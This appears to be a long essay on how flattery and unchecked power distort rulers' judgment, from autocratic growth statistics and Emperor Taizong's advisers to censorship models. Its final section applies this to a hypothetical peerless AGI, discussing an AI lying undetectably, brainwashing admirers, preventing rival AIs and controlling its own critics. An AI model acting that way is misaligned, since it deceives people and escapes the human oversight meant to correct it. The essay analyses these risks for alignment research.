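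After adjusting for each country's history, though, Blattman and colleagues found a clear penalty with only two of their six measures of personal rule. The measures often disagree, even about when Mao counts as a personal ruler. They mention poor information as a possible cause but don't test it, and they find evidence for other causes, including low private investment. Business owners won't build many factories if they fear a ruler will seize them, however well informed he is.

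### Growth seen from space

All these comparisons depend on figures that governments report about themselves. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Martinez checked reported GDP growth against satellite measurements of night-time light, which increases with economic activity and is hard to fake. He used data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to a Becker Friedman Institute summary with the same title. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. He estimates that autocracies overstate growth by about 35%, so real growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%.

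If that was also true of Blattman's autocracies, their real record was worse than it looks:

| | Reported growth | Growth if autocracies overstate it by 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Constrained autocracies | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Personal autocracies | 1.4% | 1.0% |

This is a rough correction, because the two studies cover different years and define autocracy differently. It also depends on light increasing with real growth in the same way under both kinds of government. Martinez found that differences in economic structure and development didn't explain his result.

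A ruler whose government publishes false figures may still know the true ones. In an interview with Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez says that autocracies avoid inflating figures that outsiders can check, such as those for trade. They mostly exaggerate government spending and public investment. Officials who know which numbers they can safely inflate probably have some idea of the real ones, so much of the deception seems to be aimed at outsiders.

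But a government that punishes accurate statistics can mislead itself. After the Soviet census of 1937 gave unwelcome results, the regime executed the officials in charge of it. China's Li Keqiang seems to have distrusted official figures. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, he said in 2007, when he ran Liaoning province, that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead.

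### Democracies that misjudged

Elected leaders have also gone to war on bad information. In The Hill's *Tyrants get bad information*, the psychiatrist Stephen Xenakis and the ethicist Jonathan Moreno argue that ambitious people in large organisations want to please the boss even when their lives aren't under threat. They cite Vietnam, where President Johnson and his advisers saw what they wanted to see. According to Jost, Johnson had replaced formal National Security Council meetings with small Tuesday lunches, partly because he feared dissent from his officials.

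Xenakis and Moreno's other main example is Iraq. Before the 2003 invasion, the CIA's director, George Tenet, called the case against Saddam a "slam dunk". A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that American intelligence had been wrong about almost all of Iraq's supposed weapons. It found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, but said the analysts had worked in an atmosphere that discouraged scepticism. Some of Saddam's own officials made the same mistake, so flattery can't be the whole explanation. Iraq still shows that a democracy with a free press and a large intelligence service can be confidently wrong.

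Robert Axelrod suspects that sycophancy also misled the American president about the 2026 attack on Iran. He told the Ford School of Public Policy that the American and Russian presidents had both rewarded advisers who agreed with them and punished those who didn't. But his model with Page shows only that advisers could have had a reason to encourage the attack, not that they did.

Xenakis and Moreno still think democracies are somewhat less likely to act on bad information. Democracies can also replace a leader who has made a mistake, though not always quickly. Johnson decided not to run again in 1968, but American troops fought on in Vietnam for years. George W. Bush won re-election in 2004, after inspectors failed to find the weapons.

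### Lee Kuan Yew

Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, is the usual example of a ruler who kept his judgment through decades in power. Easterly and Pennings rank him 11th among the leaders they studied and estimate that he added about 2.1 percentage points a year to growth, with a plausible range of roughly 0.7 to 3.5. Lee is famous because Singapore did well, so picking him as an example has the same problem as picking Mao. But his record still stands out after Easterly and Pennings allow for luck, growth elsewhere in Asia and growth under Singapore's other leaders.

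Growth is only indirect evidence that Lee was well informed, and he also made mistakes. In 1984, worried that educated women were having too few children, his government gave the children of mothers with degrees priority in school admissions. The policy was widely unpopular, and his party's share of the vote fell by about 13 percentage points in that year's election. The government dropped the policy in 1985.

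Lee had learned something from an election he was never likely to lose. He jailed opponents and restricted the press, but he governed through a strong party and a cabinet of able colleagues, and voters could safely vote against him. Blattman and colleagues give Singapore as an example of a constrained autocracy. Lee is a good counterexample to the idea that long rule always ruins a ruler's judgment, but a weaker one to Mill's claim that unlimited deference ruins it, because the deference he received had limits.

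### The average or the spread?

Autocracy in general seems to do little harm to average reported growth, though the night-light data suggest that autocracies overstate their growth. Personal rule may lower growth by about one percentage point a year. Growth varies more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies, but rulers' decisions may not cause most of the extra variation. By Easterly and Pennings's estimates, differences between leaders would account for only about a quarter of the extra variance in growth over ten-year reigns. Most of the rest comes from year-to-year changes within a leader's time in office, which they treat as noise.

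That noise could include some of the worst mistakes. If a ruler governs well for ten years and then ruins the harvest with a single campaign, most of the collapse will count as bad luck under the method. Flattery and fear seem especially likely to cause such errors, because they can hide a problem until it is enormous. Growth rates also leave out much of what matters most about a famine or a lost war.

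So the link between unchecked power and error is probably moderate, and it is stronger for disasters than for ordinary performance. Elected leaders may come to believe foolish things nearly as often as dictators do, but a dictator can usually carry out more of a foolish plan before anyone stops him. An able dictator can also push through good reforms that a parliament might have blocked. Outcomes would therefore vary more under dictators even if their judgment were no worse. The comparative data can't yet separate this effect from power's effect on what rulers believe.

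## What has kept some rulers informed?

Lee Kuan Yew learned from an election that voters disliked one of his policies. Most absolute rulers hold no elections they could learn from, so those who wanted the truth have tried blunt advisers, official critics, petition boxes, secret news bulletins and even a partly free press.

### Machiavelli's few wise men

In *The Prince*, written around 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli argues that a prince can protect himself from flatterers only by letting people know that the truth doesn't offend him. But if anyone may tell him the truth, people stop respecting him. Machiavelli therefore advises him to choose a few wise men and let only them speak freely, and only about what he asks. He should ask them about everything, listen patiently and favour whoever speaks most openly. Then he should decide alone and stick to his decision. If he learns that someone has kept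 the truth from him, he should show his anger.

A prince who asks for advice before giving his own view makes it harder for advisers to guess what he wants to hear. If he also gets angry when they conceal things, silence becomes risky, when it is usually their safest choice. But he still learns only about what he thinks to ask. If he doesn't suspect that his officials are inventing the harvest figures, he may never question them.

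Machiavelli thinks the method is of limited use, because "a prince who is not wise himself will never take good advice." Advisers will each pursue their own interests, so their advice will conflict, and a foolish prince can neither recognize their motives nor reconcile their advice. He could hand everything over to one very prudent man, but that man would soon take the state from him. This is an early version of the loyalty-competence trade-off.

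The prince doesn't need to be brilliant, though. In the previous chapter Machiavelli describes three kinds of mind: one understands things for itself, another recognises what others have understood, and the third does neither. A prince with the second kind can use advice because he can tell good advice from bad.

The two chapters seem compatible, though Patapan, in *Machiavellian Advisors*, sees a deliberate contradiction between them. In the first, Machiavelli says we should judge a ruler's intelligence by the men around him, and in the second he denies that advisers can make a prince wise. If only wise princes can find and use good advisers, then having good advisers is evidence of wisdom.

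Patapan is more persuasive about Machiavelli's main example, the emperor Maximilian. Maximilian told nobody his plans, then abandoned them when the people around him found out and objected. Nothing in the story suggests that the plans were bad. He seems to have failed because he liked to please people, so a prince may need a firm character as well as a good mind. Machiavelli's method can help such a prince stay informed, but a ruler who has already lost his judgment will probably choose the wrong advisers.

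### Officials whose job was to criticise

Chinese emperors had officials who were supposed to speak up without being asked. Under the Tang dynasty (618–907), remonstrance officials criticised the emperor's conduct and policies, while a separate office of censors investigated other officials. Later dynasties largely merged the two. According to the South China Morning Post, most emperors ignored the criticism or punished the critic, so many of these officials kept quiet.

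The famous exception is Emperor Taizong, who reigned from 626 to 649. He took the throne by killing two of his brothers and deposing his father. Wei Zheng had advised one of those brothers, but Taizong gave him a post and later credited him with more than two hundred submissions. ChinaFile's *A Thousand Yes-Men Cannot Equal One Honest Advisor* still presents the two men as a model.

Much of their reputation comes from a collection of court discussions that an official named Wu Jing finished about eighty years after Taizong died. McMullen (2013), in *The Big Cats Will Play*, gives good reasons to read it warily. Scholars kept the records and thought it very dangerous for an emperor to cut himself off from scholars, so they had a motive to stress how often Taizong met them. Taizong also interfered with the record. The World of Chinese reports that he insisted on seeing the court diary, which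 historians normally hid from emperors, and had them revise the entries for the year he seized power.

Even this flattering record shows Taizong losing interest in talking with his officials. In Wu Jing's account, he addresses them as a group 86 times in 23 years. Nearly a quarter of these addresses fall in the first two years, only ten come after 642, and none come after 645. Some of them may come from the same occasion, but McMullen finds a similar decline in Taizong's exchanges with individual officials. In 638 Wei told Taizong that he was less willing to hear dissent than he used to be.

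Taizong often listened without changing his mind. McMullen says Taizong typically thanked a critic, gave him a reward and ignored the advice. When one adviser objected to refurbishing a summer palace, Taizong defended the project, paid the man and carried on. Officials talked him out of rebuilding the palaces at Luoyang in 630 and again in 631, but he later told a palace carpenter to go ahead. He probably made many of his most disputed decisions deep inside the palace, among favourites and attendants, and defended them to his officials afterwards.

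Criticism was also dangerous. In 634 a county official complained that the building work burdened local people, and Taizong was furious until Wei calmed him down. Taizong also admitted to having one of his ministers killed in a rage.

Wei died in 643. The next year Taizong decided to lead an army against Koguryŏ, a kingdom in Manchuria and northern Korea where an official had murdered the king. D'Haeseleer writes in *Tang Taizong in Korea* that all but one of his advisers strongly opposed his going in person. Two of his closest advisers may also have tried a subtler warning, through a history they edited and presented to him in 644. The historian Michael Rogers argues that they shaped its biography of Fu Jian, a fourth-century ruler whose great invasion of the south had failed, as a lesson for Taizong.

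Taizong went anyway. His army took ten fortresses but gave up at Ansi after a four-month siege, and a blizzard killed many of the soldiers on the way home. Taizong said that Wei would have stopped him if Wei had still been alive. He had earlier ordered Wei's gravestone torn down after hearing that Wei had been involved in factional politics, even though Taizong had written the epitaph himself. Now he had the gravestone put back.

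Taizong had plenty of honest advisers in 644, although people usually tell this story as a tribute to the value of having one. Nearly all of them told him not to go, and he dismissed the warning, much as Stalin did in June 1941. Wei might have been more persuasive, though Taizong had overruled his critics often enough while Wei was alive.

### Going round the courtiers

A ruler who distrusts his officials can invite ordinary people to write to him. In 686 Empress Wu, a former concubine of Taizong who would later take the throne herself, set up a bronze urn at the palace for messages from the public. It had separate compartments for criticism of the government, grievances and secret reports. According to the traditional account, somebody soon used it to denounce the urn's designer for making weapons for rebels, and she had him executed. She learned things from the urn that her officials might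 not have told her, but it also became a tool for informers.

Letters to a ruler pass through other people's hands, and one of those people may be the subject of the complaint. During the Great Leap famine, local authorities in China intercepted letters to Mao. Online complaints can be blocked too. For *Concealing Corruption*, Pan and Chen (2018) obtained internal messages between a Chinese agency that monitors online complaints and the officials above it. Stanford News (2018) reports that complaints about embezzlement, graft or violence by officials were less likely to go up the hierarchy than complaints about pollution or education policy. The agency mostly omitted awkward complaints, especially those about officials' own associates, rather than falsifying them. Its superiors could therefore get a false picture even when every complaint they read was genuine.

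Local officials seem to fear such complaints. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu sent online requests to 2,103 Chinese county governments, and about a third replied. Counties were considerably more responsive when the writer threatened to tell their superiors or to organise a protest. This fear can make local officials behave better, but it also gives them a reason to block complaints.

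Communist governments also had journalists write confidential reports for top officials. The Soviet news agency TASS produced restricted bulletins for officials, and newspapers sent party leaders summaries of readers' letters that they would never have printed. China has a similar system of confidential publications. *Eyes Only* (Dimitrov 2025), an article for The China Story, describes a secret bulletin, *Neibu cankao*, that ran to 3,612 issues between September 1949 and December 1964, about twenty a month. The same journalists write for the public and the confidential press, and editors decide which version goes where.

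Early in the Covid outbreak, a reporter called Liao warned Beijing in a confidential report about a mysterious and dangerous illness, according to the Associated Press' *In Xi's China, even internal reports fall prey to censorship*. Her public articles, meanwhile, assured readers that the disease didn't spread between people.

Such a bulletin lets the ruler learn what is wrong without informing his opponents, but it can't have been enough by itself, because *Neibu cankao* kept appearing all through the famine. The people who write the reports also depend on the ruler. A dozen Chinese academics, businesspeople and state journalists told the Associated Press that as Xi Jinping gathered more power, it had become risky to question the party line even in confidential reports. Dimitrov thinks these reports are still of central importance to party leaders. Both may be right, in which case China's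 leaders are relying heavily on reports whose writers are becoming less frank.

Secret police can report on the public's mood as well. Egorov and Sonin point out in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026) that a ruler who relies on secret police has to share power and money with them. Nasser's intelligence agencies, for example, answered to his rival Amer. Such reports can still fail badly. Hosni Mubarak of Egypt seemed unaware of how unpopular he was until the day before he lost power in 2011.

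### A press that also informs the public

Independent journalists don't owe their jobs to the ruler, so they have less reason to flatter him. But they also tell everyone else whatever they tell him. Egorov, Sonin and Sergei Guriev published a model in 2009 of when a dictator will accept that.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the reasoning. Suppose a dictator collects 100 in taxes when a free press exposes bad officials, and only 60 when it doesn't. The press also tells citizens about his own failings, so his chance of staying in power is 85% with a free press and 95% with censorship. What he should do depends on how much oil money he gets for as long as he stays in power:

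| Oil money | Expected income with a free press | Expected income with censorship |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 × 85% = 85 | 60 × 95% = 57 |
| 500 | 600 × 85% = 510 | 560 × 95% = 532 |

Without oil, the dictator needs competent officials and tolerates the journalists. With enough oil (above 280 in this example), he cares more about keeping power than about good government, and he censors them. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin found, as they expected, that dictatorships with more oil had less media freedom, while oil made no difference among democracies. Oil money also pays for policemen and censors, which might explain some of the link.

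*China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2014) models a regime that lets journalists investigate lower officials but adjusts how much they may publish. Their reports improve local government. But if discontent is widespread, the reports can show angry people how many others are angry and help them organise an uprising. So the regime allows less reporting when social tension is high. In an extension of the model, the internet may lead the regime to restrict journalists further, because the regime can't control what people learn online.

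This arrangement may well keep a regime in power. But the ruler hears least from journalists when his subjects are angriest, and then depends more on the officials who made them angry.

### Ordering someone to disagree

A ruler can also appoint someone to argue against him. From 1587, the Catholic Church had a similar official, the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood.

Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s suggest that one dissenter can make others less likely to go along with a wrong majority. Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People agreed with the actors about 37% of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, people agreed with the majority only about a quarter as often. In one version the dissenting actor's answer was even more wrong than the majority's, and people's errors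 still fell to 9%. A minister who speaks up may therefore free his colleagues to say what they think, even if he is wrong.

Asch's dissenters appeared to mean what they said. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues Keith Brown and John Rogers tested whether someone only playing the part of a dissenter is as effective. Some groups heard a sincere dissenter, and others heard a devil's advocate argue the same position. Some of the groups with an advocate knew that the advocate agreed with the position, some knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and some didn't know the advocate's real view. People thought of more and better solutions after hearing the sincere dissenter than after hearing any of the advocates. In a related experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate thought up further arguments for what they already believed.

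Surprisingly, even an advocate who believed her own case did worse once she had the role. Perhaps people listen differently to someone who is taking a risk. They may wonder why she would go to such trouble, whereas an appointed critic is only doing her job.

Later studies also found that groups did better when their members really disagreed. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already like. Putting people with different opinions together reduced this bias more than using a devil's advocate did. In a 2006 study, Schulz-Hardt and another team gave 135 groups of three a hiring problem that they could solve only by pooling what each member knew. Groups whose members all began by preferring the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the best one.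 Groups whose members began with different preferences found the best candidate significantly more often, even when nobody had preferred that candidate at the start.

A devil's advocate might be more useful at a court where people fear the ruler than in these experiments, where nobody had a boss who could imprison them. The role gives one person permission to say what others are thinking. Axelrod and Page's procedure of making everyone consider the worst case has the same advantage.

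But a role can also make a sincere critic easier to ignore. James Thomson, who had worked in Lyndon Johnson's White House, wrote in 1968 about George Ball, a senior diplomat who really did oppose escalating the war in Vietnam. Ball's colleagues came to treat him as their official devil's advocate. Everyone involved could then feel that his case had been heard, and the escalation continued.

### Channels a ruler cannot close

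All these arrangements last only as long as the ruler wants them. He can stop asking questions, lock the petition box, replace the editors or send his critics to the frontier. He is most likely to do so when the news is bad or he has become sure of himself, which is when he most needs to be informed.

The possibility also makes people less honest beforehand. In the spring of 1957 the Chinese Communist Party invited intellectuals to criticise it. Within weeks it turned on those who did, and eventually labelled about 550,000 people as rightists. Even a ruler who sincerely wants criticism can't easily promise that he always will. If there is a 10% chance each year that he will turn against his critics, the chance that he will do so within ten years is about 65%, and he will still have their earlier criticism on file.

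Custom and reputation can restrain a ruler a little. D'Haeseleer cites the historian Howard Wechsler's view that Taizong was preoccupied with how later generations would see him. That probably protected some of his critics, since a ruler who wants to be remembered as a good listener can't punish everyone who criticizes him. But it didn't oblige him to follow their advice.

A ruler has to take more notice of a source of information when other people have the power to keep it open. In 1988 Chile's dictator, Augusto Pinochet, held a referendum on giving him eight more years in office, as his own constitution required. He seems to have expected to win, but got only about 44% of the vote. That night he asked the other members of the junta for emergency powers, but the commanders of the other armed services refused, so he had to accept the result.

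Law courts work in a similar way. Unlike a courtier, a judge has to hear both sides before deciding, but he needs protection from the ruler. In 1607 the English judge Edward Coke told James I that the king couldn't decide lawsuits himself because he hadn't studied the law. James dismissed him in 1616. The Act of Settlement of 1701 made English judges much safer by stopping kings from removing them at will.

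Elections and courts give a ruler only limited information. A vote can show him that people are unhappy without showing why, and a court hears only the cases that people bring. Both also reduce his power, which is why rulers resist them. A ruler with truly unchecked power has neither, and failure is the main source of bad news that he can't shut off.

Failure usually comes late, and a ruler may not learn much from it. After his failure at Ansi, Taizong regretted the campaign and considered himself beaten by "petty barbarians". Yet by 648 he had ordered a large fleet to carry supplies for another attack. Fang Xuanling, his closest adviser, wrote from his deathbed to object. He pointed out that condemned criminals got three reviews before execution, while the emperor was sending innocent soldiers to die far from home. D'Haeseleer thinks Fang dared to write this only because he was dying anyway.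 Taizong kept preparing for the war until his death in 649, when he left instructions for his heir to call it off.

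## Would a humanlike AGI without peers lose its judgment in the same way?

Emperor Taizong overruled advisers who were roughly as able as he was. An AGI far more capable than any human would have no such advisers. If its designers had also made it care what people thought of it, it might want praise as much as any ruler does and have nobody near it who could judge whether the praise was deserved.

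### Building a machine that wants approval

Steven Byrnes studies how to make brain-like AGI safe. Such an AGI would get its knowledge and motives from algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Nobody has built one, though some of his colleagues at the organisation Astera are trying. He doesn't expect language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, to become AGI, so he is writing about a different kind of machine.

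In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes two learning processes that would run continuously in a humanlike AGI, as he thinks they do in people. One learns what the world is like from the senses, and the other learns what to want from reward signals. For example, a woman gains a belief when she hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and a desire when she tries a new hobby and enjoys it.

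In people, the reward signals come from innate drives, such as the ones that make pain unpleasant and food pleasant when we're hungry. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes places these drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and thinks some of them give rise to compassion, friendship and spite. An AGI's programmers would have to write its drives themselves, as code called a reward function.

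Byrnes wants to give an AGI versions of two human social drives. Sympathy Reward, the subject of *Social drives 1* (2025), makes people feel good when they think a friend is happy and bad when they think a friend is suffering. Approval Reward is the same reaction to a friend's feelings about oneself, so people enjoy being thought well of by those they care about. Byrnes argues in *Social drives 2* (2025) that people get a fainter version of this reward by imagining approval, perhaps 10,000 times a day, and that this habit leads to pride. Someone whose friends admire baggy jeans feels a little proud of wearing them even when no friend is there to see. Byrnes would leave out the opposite drives, which make people enjoy their enemies' suffering and pick fights with them.

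An AGI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, because it would care only about how people felt. Approval Reward works against this, since people who have it take pride in following norms and respecting what others want.

The brain circuit that Byrnes thinks produces both drives is hypothetical. He explains in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) that a brain-like AGI would have Approval Reward only if programmers put it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Almost all published reward functions respond only to what a machine does, whereas Approval Reward also has to respond to what the machine is thinking.

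### Would it behave well if nobody could catch it?

In section 3.2 of *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines an argument between a pessimist and an optimist about whether these drives would keep working in a machine with overwhelming power.

The pessimist thinks people behave well partly because somebody might catch them. Byrnes is unusually scrupulous about honesty, and when he feels tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding out and feels ashamed. He pictures this because it could happen. A powerful enough AGI could think of lies that nobody could detect, and then nothing would hold it back. On this view, Approval Reward makes people cooperate when they have similar power and can catch and shame each other, but it would fail between an AGI and humans.

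The optimist answers that Approval Reward also creates desires that don't require a real audience. Some people care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, but they don't scheme to make the cartoon character like them, because it doesn't exist.

The pessimist says that kind of pride may last for a while, but in the long run it needs real approval and a real risk of shame. People do lose their judgment when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist offers Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, though a weak one, since voters and colleagues could still check him. He also suggests that if humans do need occasional contact with people who could catch them, engineers might find the mechanism responsible and adjust it so that an AGI doesn't need such contact. The pessimist doubts that they could.

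The optimist points out that Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public if he's confident that he's right. Someone who mainly feared disapproval would feel the reverse. Byrnes's shame seems to come from wanting to see himself as honest and correct, and he would want that in private too.

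He concludes that motives like this can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but "it's not automatic" and depends on the right setup. The evidence is rather thin, because it is mostly the introspection of one man who has spent his life among people who could catch him. In *Social drives 2* he compares the reluctance to break a norm in secret to the fear of a spider in a sealed box, which doesn't disappear as soon as you know the spider can't get out. The comparison explains why good habits might outlast the threat of exposure, but it doesn't show that they would last for ever in a machine that never stops learning.

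### Why honesty isn't enough

An AGI could be perfectly honest and still be wrong, because honesty only requires it to say what it believes. Byrnes's dialogue is mainly about conduct, and in it other people matter because they might catch the AGI and shame it. They would also help its judgment, because they know things it doesn't and might notice its mistakes. Even if engineers could remove an AGI's need for an audience, that wouldn't tell it what objections other people would raise.

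Byrnes takes pride in being correct as well as honest. But a reader commenting on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests that even this pride may depend on other people, because someone who feels sure he is right also half expects his peers to agree with him eventually. If they don't, he has a reason to think again, which an AGI without peers would lack.

So even if the optimist is right about conduct, the things that mislead rulers might still mislead a well-meaning AGI.

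### Would people flatter it?

People would have plenty of reason to flatter an AGI that controlled things they needed, just as the Russian governors who depended most on Putin praised him most. Admiration has a similar effect. Byrnes considers himself frank and independent-minded, but the few times he has talked to famous people he admires, he has felt an unusually strong urge to please and impress them. Many people would probably feel the same about an AGI that had cured their children.

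A kind AGI would also face a problem that tyrants have less often. Byrnes notes in *Social drives 1* that if someone cares about your wellbeing, you can influence him through what you feel or pretend to feel. A town's residents could exaggerate their misery to get a new hospital, or their gratitude to stay in favour.

Fear should do less damage around a kind AGI than at a tyrant's court, because the AGI wouldn't imprison anyone for an unwelcome warning. But people would have to trust it to stay kind.

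The AGI could also look for flattery more systematically than any king. If it favoured a plan, it could ask 2,000 people what they thought and tell only half of them its own view first. If 80% of the people who knew its view approved of the plan and only 60% of the others did, then half of those who would have objected changed their answer once they knew what it thought. Some of them may have sensibly taken its opinion as evidence, so the gap doesn't measure flattery exactly, but the answers of the people who weren't told would be more informative. The AGI could run this test every day on thousands of strangers, while a king could run it only on a handful of courtiers, who would soon tell each other about it.

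The test works only while people can't guess what the AGI wants, and its preferences would be hard to hide once it had been in charge for a few years. A king could hide his by pretending to hold the opposite opinion, but an AGI proud of its honesty would presumably refuse to do that. So flattery would be a serious problem for an AGI, though probably easier to manage than it is for a dictator.

### Would it choose weak critics?

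In Egorov and Sonin's model, a ruler hires less competent advisers because he fears that able ones would betray him. An AGI that did not fear being overthrown would not have this reason to avoid able advisers, so it could appoint the most capable and blunt critics it could find.

But Byrnes thinks Approval Reward by itself also leads powerful people to surround themselves with flunkies, since flunkies are nice to be around. In *Social drives 2* he lists several ways people escape the sting of disapproval. They can stop paying attention to the critic, come to see him as an enemy or as someone who doesn't matter, or persuade themselves that he approves of them after all. An AGI might find it especially easy to decide that its critics didn't matter, because they really would be less able than it was.

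The AGI's programmers could help it keep its judgment by choosing whose approval it cared about. Byrnes suggests doing this with software that recognises particular people on video. The programmers might pick a dozen knowledgeable people known for being difficult, but those twelve would then have enormous influence, and everyone else would have a reason to flatter them.

The AGI would also be secure only as long as nobody built a rival. Byrnes expects that an AGI acting on its own to protect the world would stop any dangerous rival from arising. It might allow a friendly equal, but it would have to be very sure that the equal was friendly, because an AI capable of finding its mistakes might also be capable of overthrowing it. A dictator faces the loyalty-competence trade-off each time he makes an appointment, while an AGI might face it only once, when it decided whether to have any peers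 at all, and it could choose to have none for decent reasons.

### Would it make its own admirers?

Byrnes's pessimist fears that an AGI that wanted admiration would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more. That would be monstrous, and mainly a failure of values. It would also destroy information, because the AGI would learn nothing from praise it had put in people's heads, just as Xenophon's Hiero learned nothing from praise that people would have given him anyway.

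A milder process could have much the same effect. Suppose 40% of people agree with the AGI about how they should live, and each year it persuades a tenth of those who don't, just by answering their questions. After ten years, 79% agree with it. If the AGI counts how many people share its view, it may take the increase as a sign that it was right, even though the increase came from its own influence. This can happen without anyone lying, and most of the people who agree may do so sincerely.

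Byrnes's optimist responds to a similar worry, that an AGI might slowly shift society's norms towards whatever it wanted. The optimist argues that human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, whereas a single AGI with foresight could notice that it was changing people's opinions. If it took pride in respecting those opinions, it would see the change as bad and stop. This would work if the AGI kept track of its influence. It could, for example, give more weight to what people believed before they had talked to it, though after a generation or two there might be nobody left who had formed their beliefs without it.

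The AGI might instead fool itself by rewriting its own mind to believe that everyone was flourishing. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes argues that it wouldn't. If a supervillain threatened to blow up the moon, someone who loved the moon wouldn't want to be tricked into thinking that a paper circle on the ceiling was the moon, because they would judge the idea by what they care about now, which is the real moon. A commenter on the post points out that humans fail to resist this kind of self-deception all the time.

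They usually fail less deliberately than by choosing to believe something false, and an AGI might do the same.

### Could it avoid the truth without any courtiers?

In *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes explains why wishful thinking has limits. The part of the brain that models the world learns by predicting sensory input, so someone who hopes their wallet is full of cash but finds it empty soon believes it's empty. But people choose where to look, so a man who wants to believe socialists are violent can search for news stories about violent socialists and read the top fifty. His brain will learn from them in the normal way, and he'll end up sincerely convinced.

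The same thing can happen when someone just doesn't look. Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of people who are fairly sure they're behind on their taxes and dread opening their budgeting program. Reward can't easily make them believe the taxes are paid, but it can train them not to check, much as the king sent away the sealed letter.

Byrnes expects future AIs to have this weakness too, though he thinks it may not matter very much. It would probably matter more in an AGI without peers, because when one of a group of equals avoids bad news, another usually has a reason to look at it.

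An AGI could make its own critics by copying itself. Unlike any human critic, a copy would be as able as the original, and it could work on a problem separately and compare answers. But copies share whatever errors came from their common design and training. Suppose each copy is wrong on 10% of questions, 8% because of a flaw they all have and 2% because of slips that differ from copy to copy. A vote among a hundred copies would remove nearly all the slips but leave the shared errors, so accuracy would rise only from 90% to 92%, even though the copies' agreement would look like a hundred separate opinions.

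Copies might also be reluctant critics. Byrnes argues that looking for flaws in a plan is discouraging for anyone who wants it to work, which is why organisations use "red teams", separate groups whose role gives them a reason to want the plan to fail. A copy that had inherited the original's hopes for a plan would tend to stop looking for flaws too early.

Designers could change that by training some copies on different material and rewarding them only for finding mistakes. These copies would be more like Nemeth's sincere dissenters than her devil's advocates, because they really would want the plan to fail. They would count as peers only if the original couldn't switch them off when it disliked their answers, which would mean it had given up some of its power.

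### Could it recognise a good objection?

Suppose the AGI is right in 990 of every 1,000 decisions, and a human critic can tell a good decision from a bad one 70% of the time. The critic will object to 297 of the good decisions and 7 of the bad ones, so only about one in 43 of his objections is sound. An AGI that learned from experience would correctly conclude that the critic was nearly always wrong when he disagreed with it.

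The AGI need not be vain for this to happen. See and her colleagues found some evidence that feeling powerful makes people listen less, and nobody knows whether a brain-like AGI would share that tendency. Even without it, the AGI would have good statistical reasons to expect any given objection to be mistaken. The seven it dismissed might include objections to its worst errors.

The AGI could investigate all 304, though, which a busy king would not have time to do. Checking an argument is often easier than thinking of it, so a less able critic can still be useful if the AGI checks his argument and ignores his track record. It could also use several critics. If five people with the same ability reasoned independently and all objected, there would be about a 41% chance that they were right.

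Neither remedy works if the AGI has already shaped its critics or if its mistake affects how it checks. Five people who learned economics from the same AGI aren't independent, so their agreement is far weaker evidence than agreement among five people who are. If the AGI is wrong about which considerations count, it will examine a sound objection carefully and find it irrelevant.

### Bridges and wishes

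The AGI's best defence is to test its beliefs against the world. If it wants to know whether a bridge will stand, it can calculate the load, build a model and drive lorries over the finished bridge. What its courtiers say won't change whether the bridge holds. Byrnes points out that people seldom deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they get wet if they're wrong, but often deceive themselves about politics, where a false belief does them little harm.

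A reader commenting on *[Valence series] 3. Valence & Beliefs* proposes building this in by training AIs whose only innate drive, apart from predicting their immediate input, is to do well in forecasting tournaments. Such an AI would get thousands of corrections that no flatterer could intercept. An AGI without peers could therefore stay well informed about most of engineering and a good deal of science. It would do worse on questions where feedback comes late or only once, such as whether to start a war.

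The AGI's main evidence of whether the people on the riverbank want a bridge is what they say, and they may say what they think it wants to hear. Sympathy Reward doesn't solve this because, as Byrnes explains in *Social drives 1*, it responds to how people seem to be doing, which can differ from how they are. He adds that sympathetic people, especially inattentive ones, often want others to have what they would like themselves.

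Imagine an AGI is deciding whether to move a town of 10,000 people away from a river that floods. Moving would make each person who wants to go better off by 1 unit and each person who wants to stay worse off by 4. The AGI cares about all of them equally, so it should move the town only if more than 80% want to go. Only half do, but 90% say they do because they depend on the AGI and have guessed that it likes the idea.

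| | What the AGI believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| People who want to go | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| People who want to stay | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Total effect of moving the town | +5,000 | −15,000 |

The AGI does great harm by moving the town, even though its values are excellent. This is purely a failure of judgment, because the AGI would have left the town alone if its beliefs had been accurate.

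A less caring AGI would have done no harm here. Suppose the AGI values the effort of the move at 1,000. If it gave people's welfare only a tenth of the weight, it would expect a benefit of 500, too little to justify the effort, and would not go ahead. Good values can make a false belief more dangerous because they make an agent act on its beliefs about what is good for people.

If an AGI designs a bad bridge, it can see the bridge fall down, but if it wrongly relocates a town, it may not find out. The people it moved still depend on it, so they may smile and thank it for their new houses even if they wish they had stayed. The AGI sees happy faces, gets its Sympathy Reward and comes to like relocating towns.

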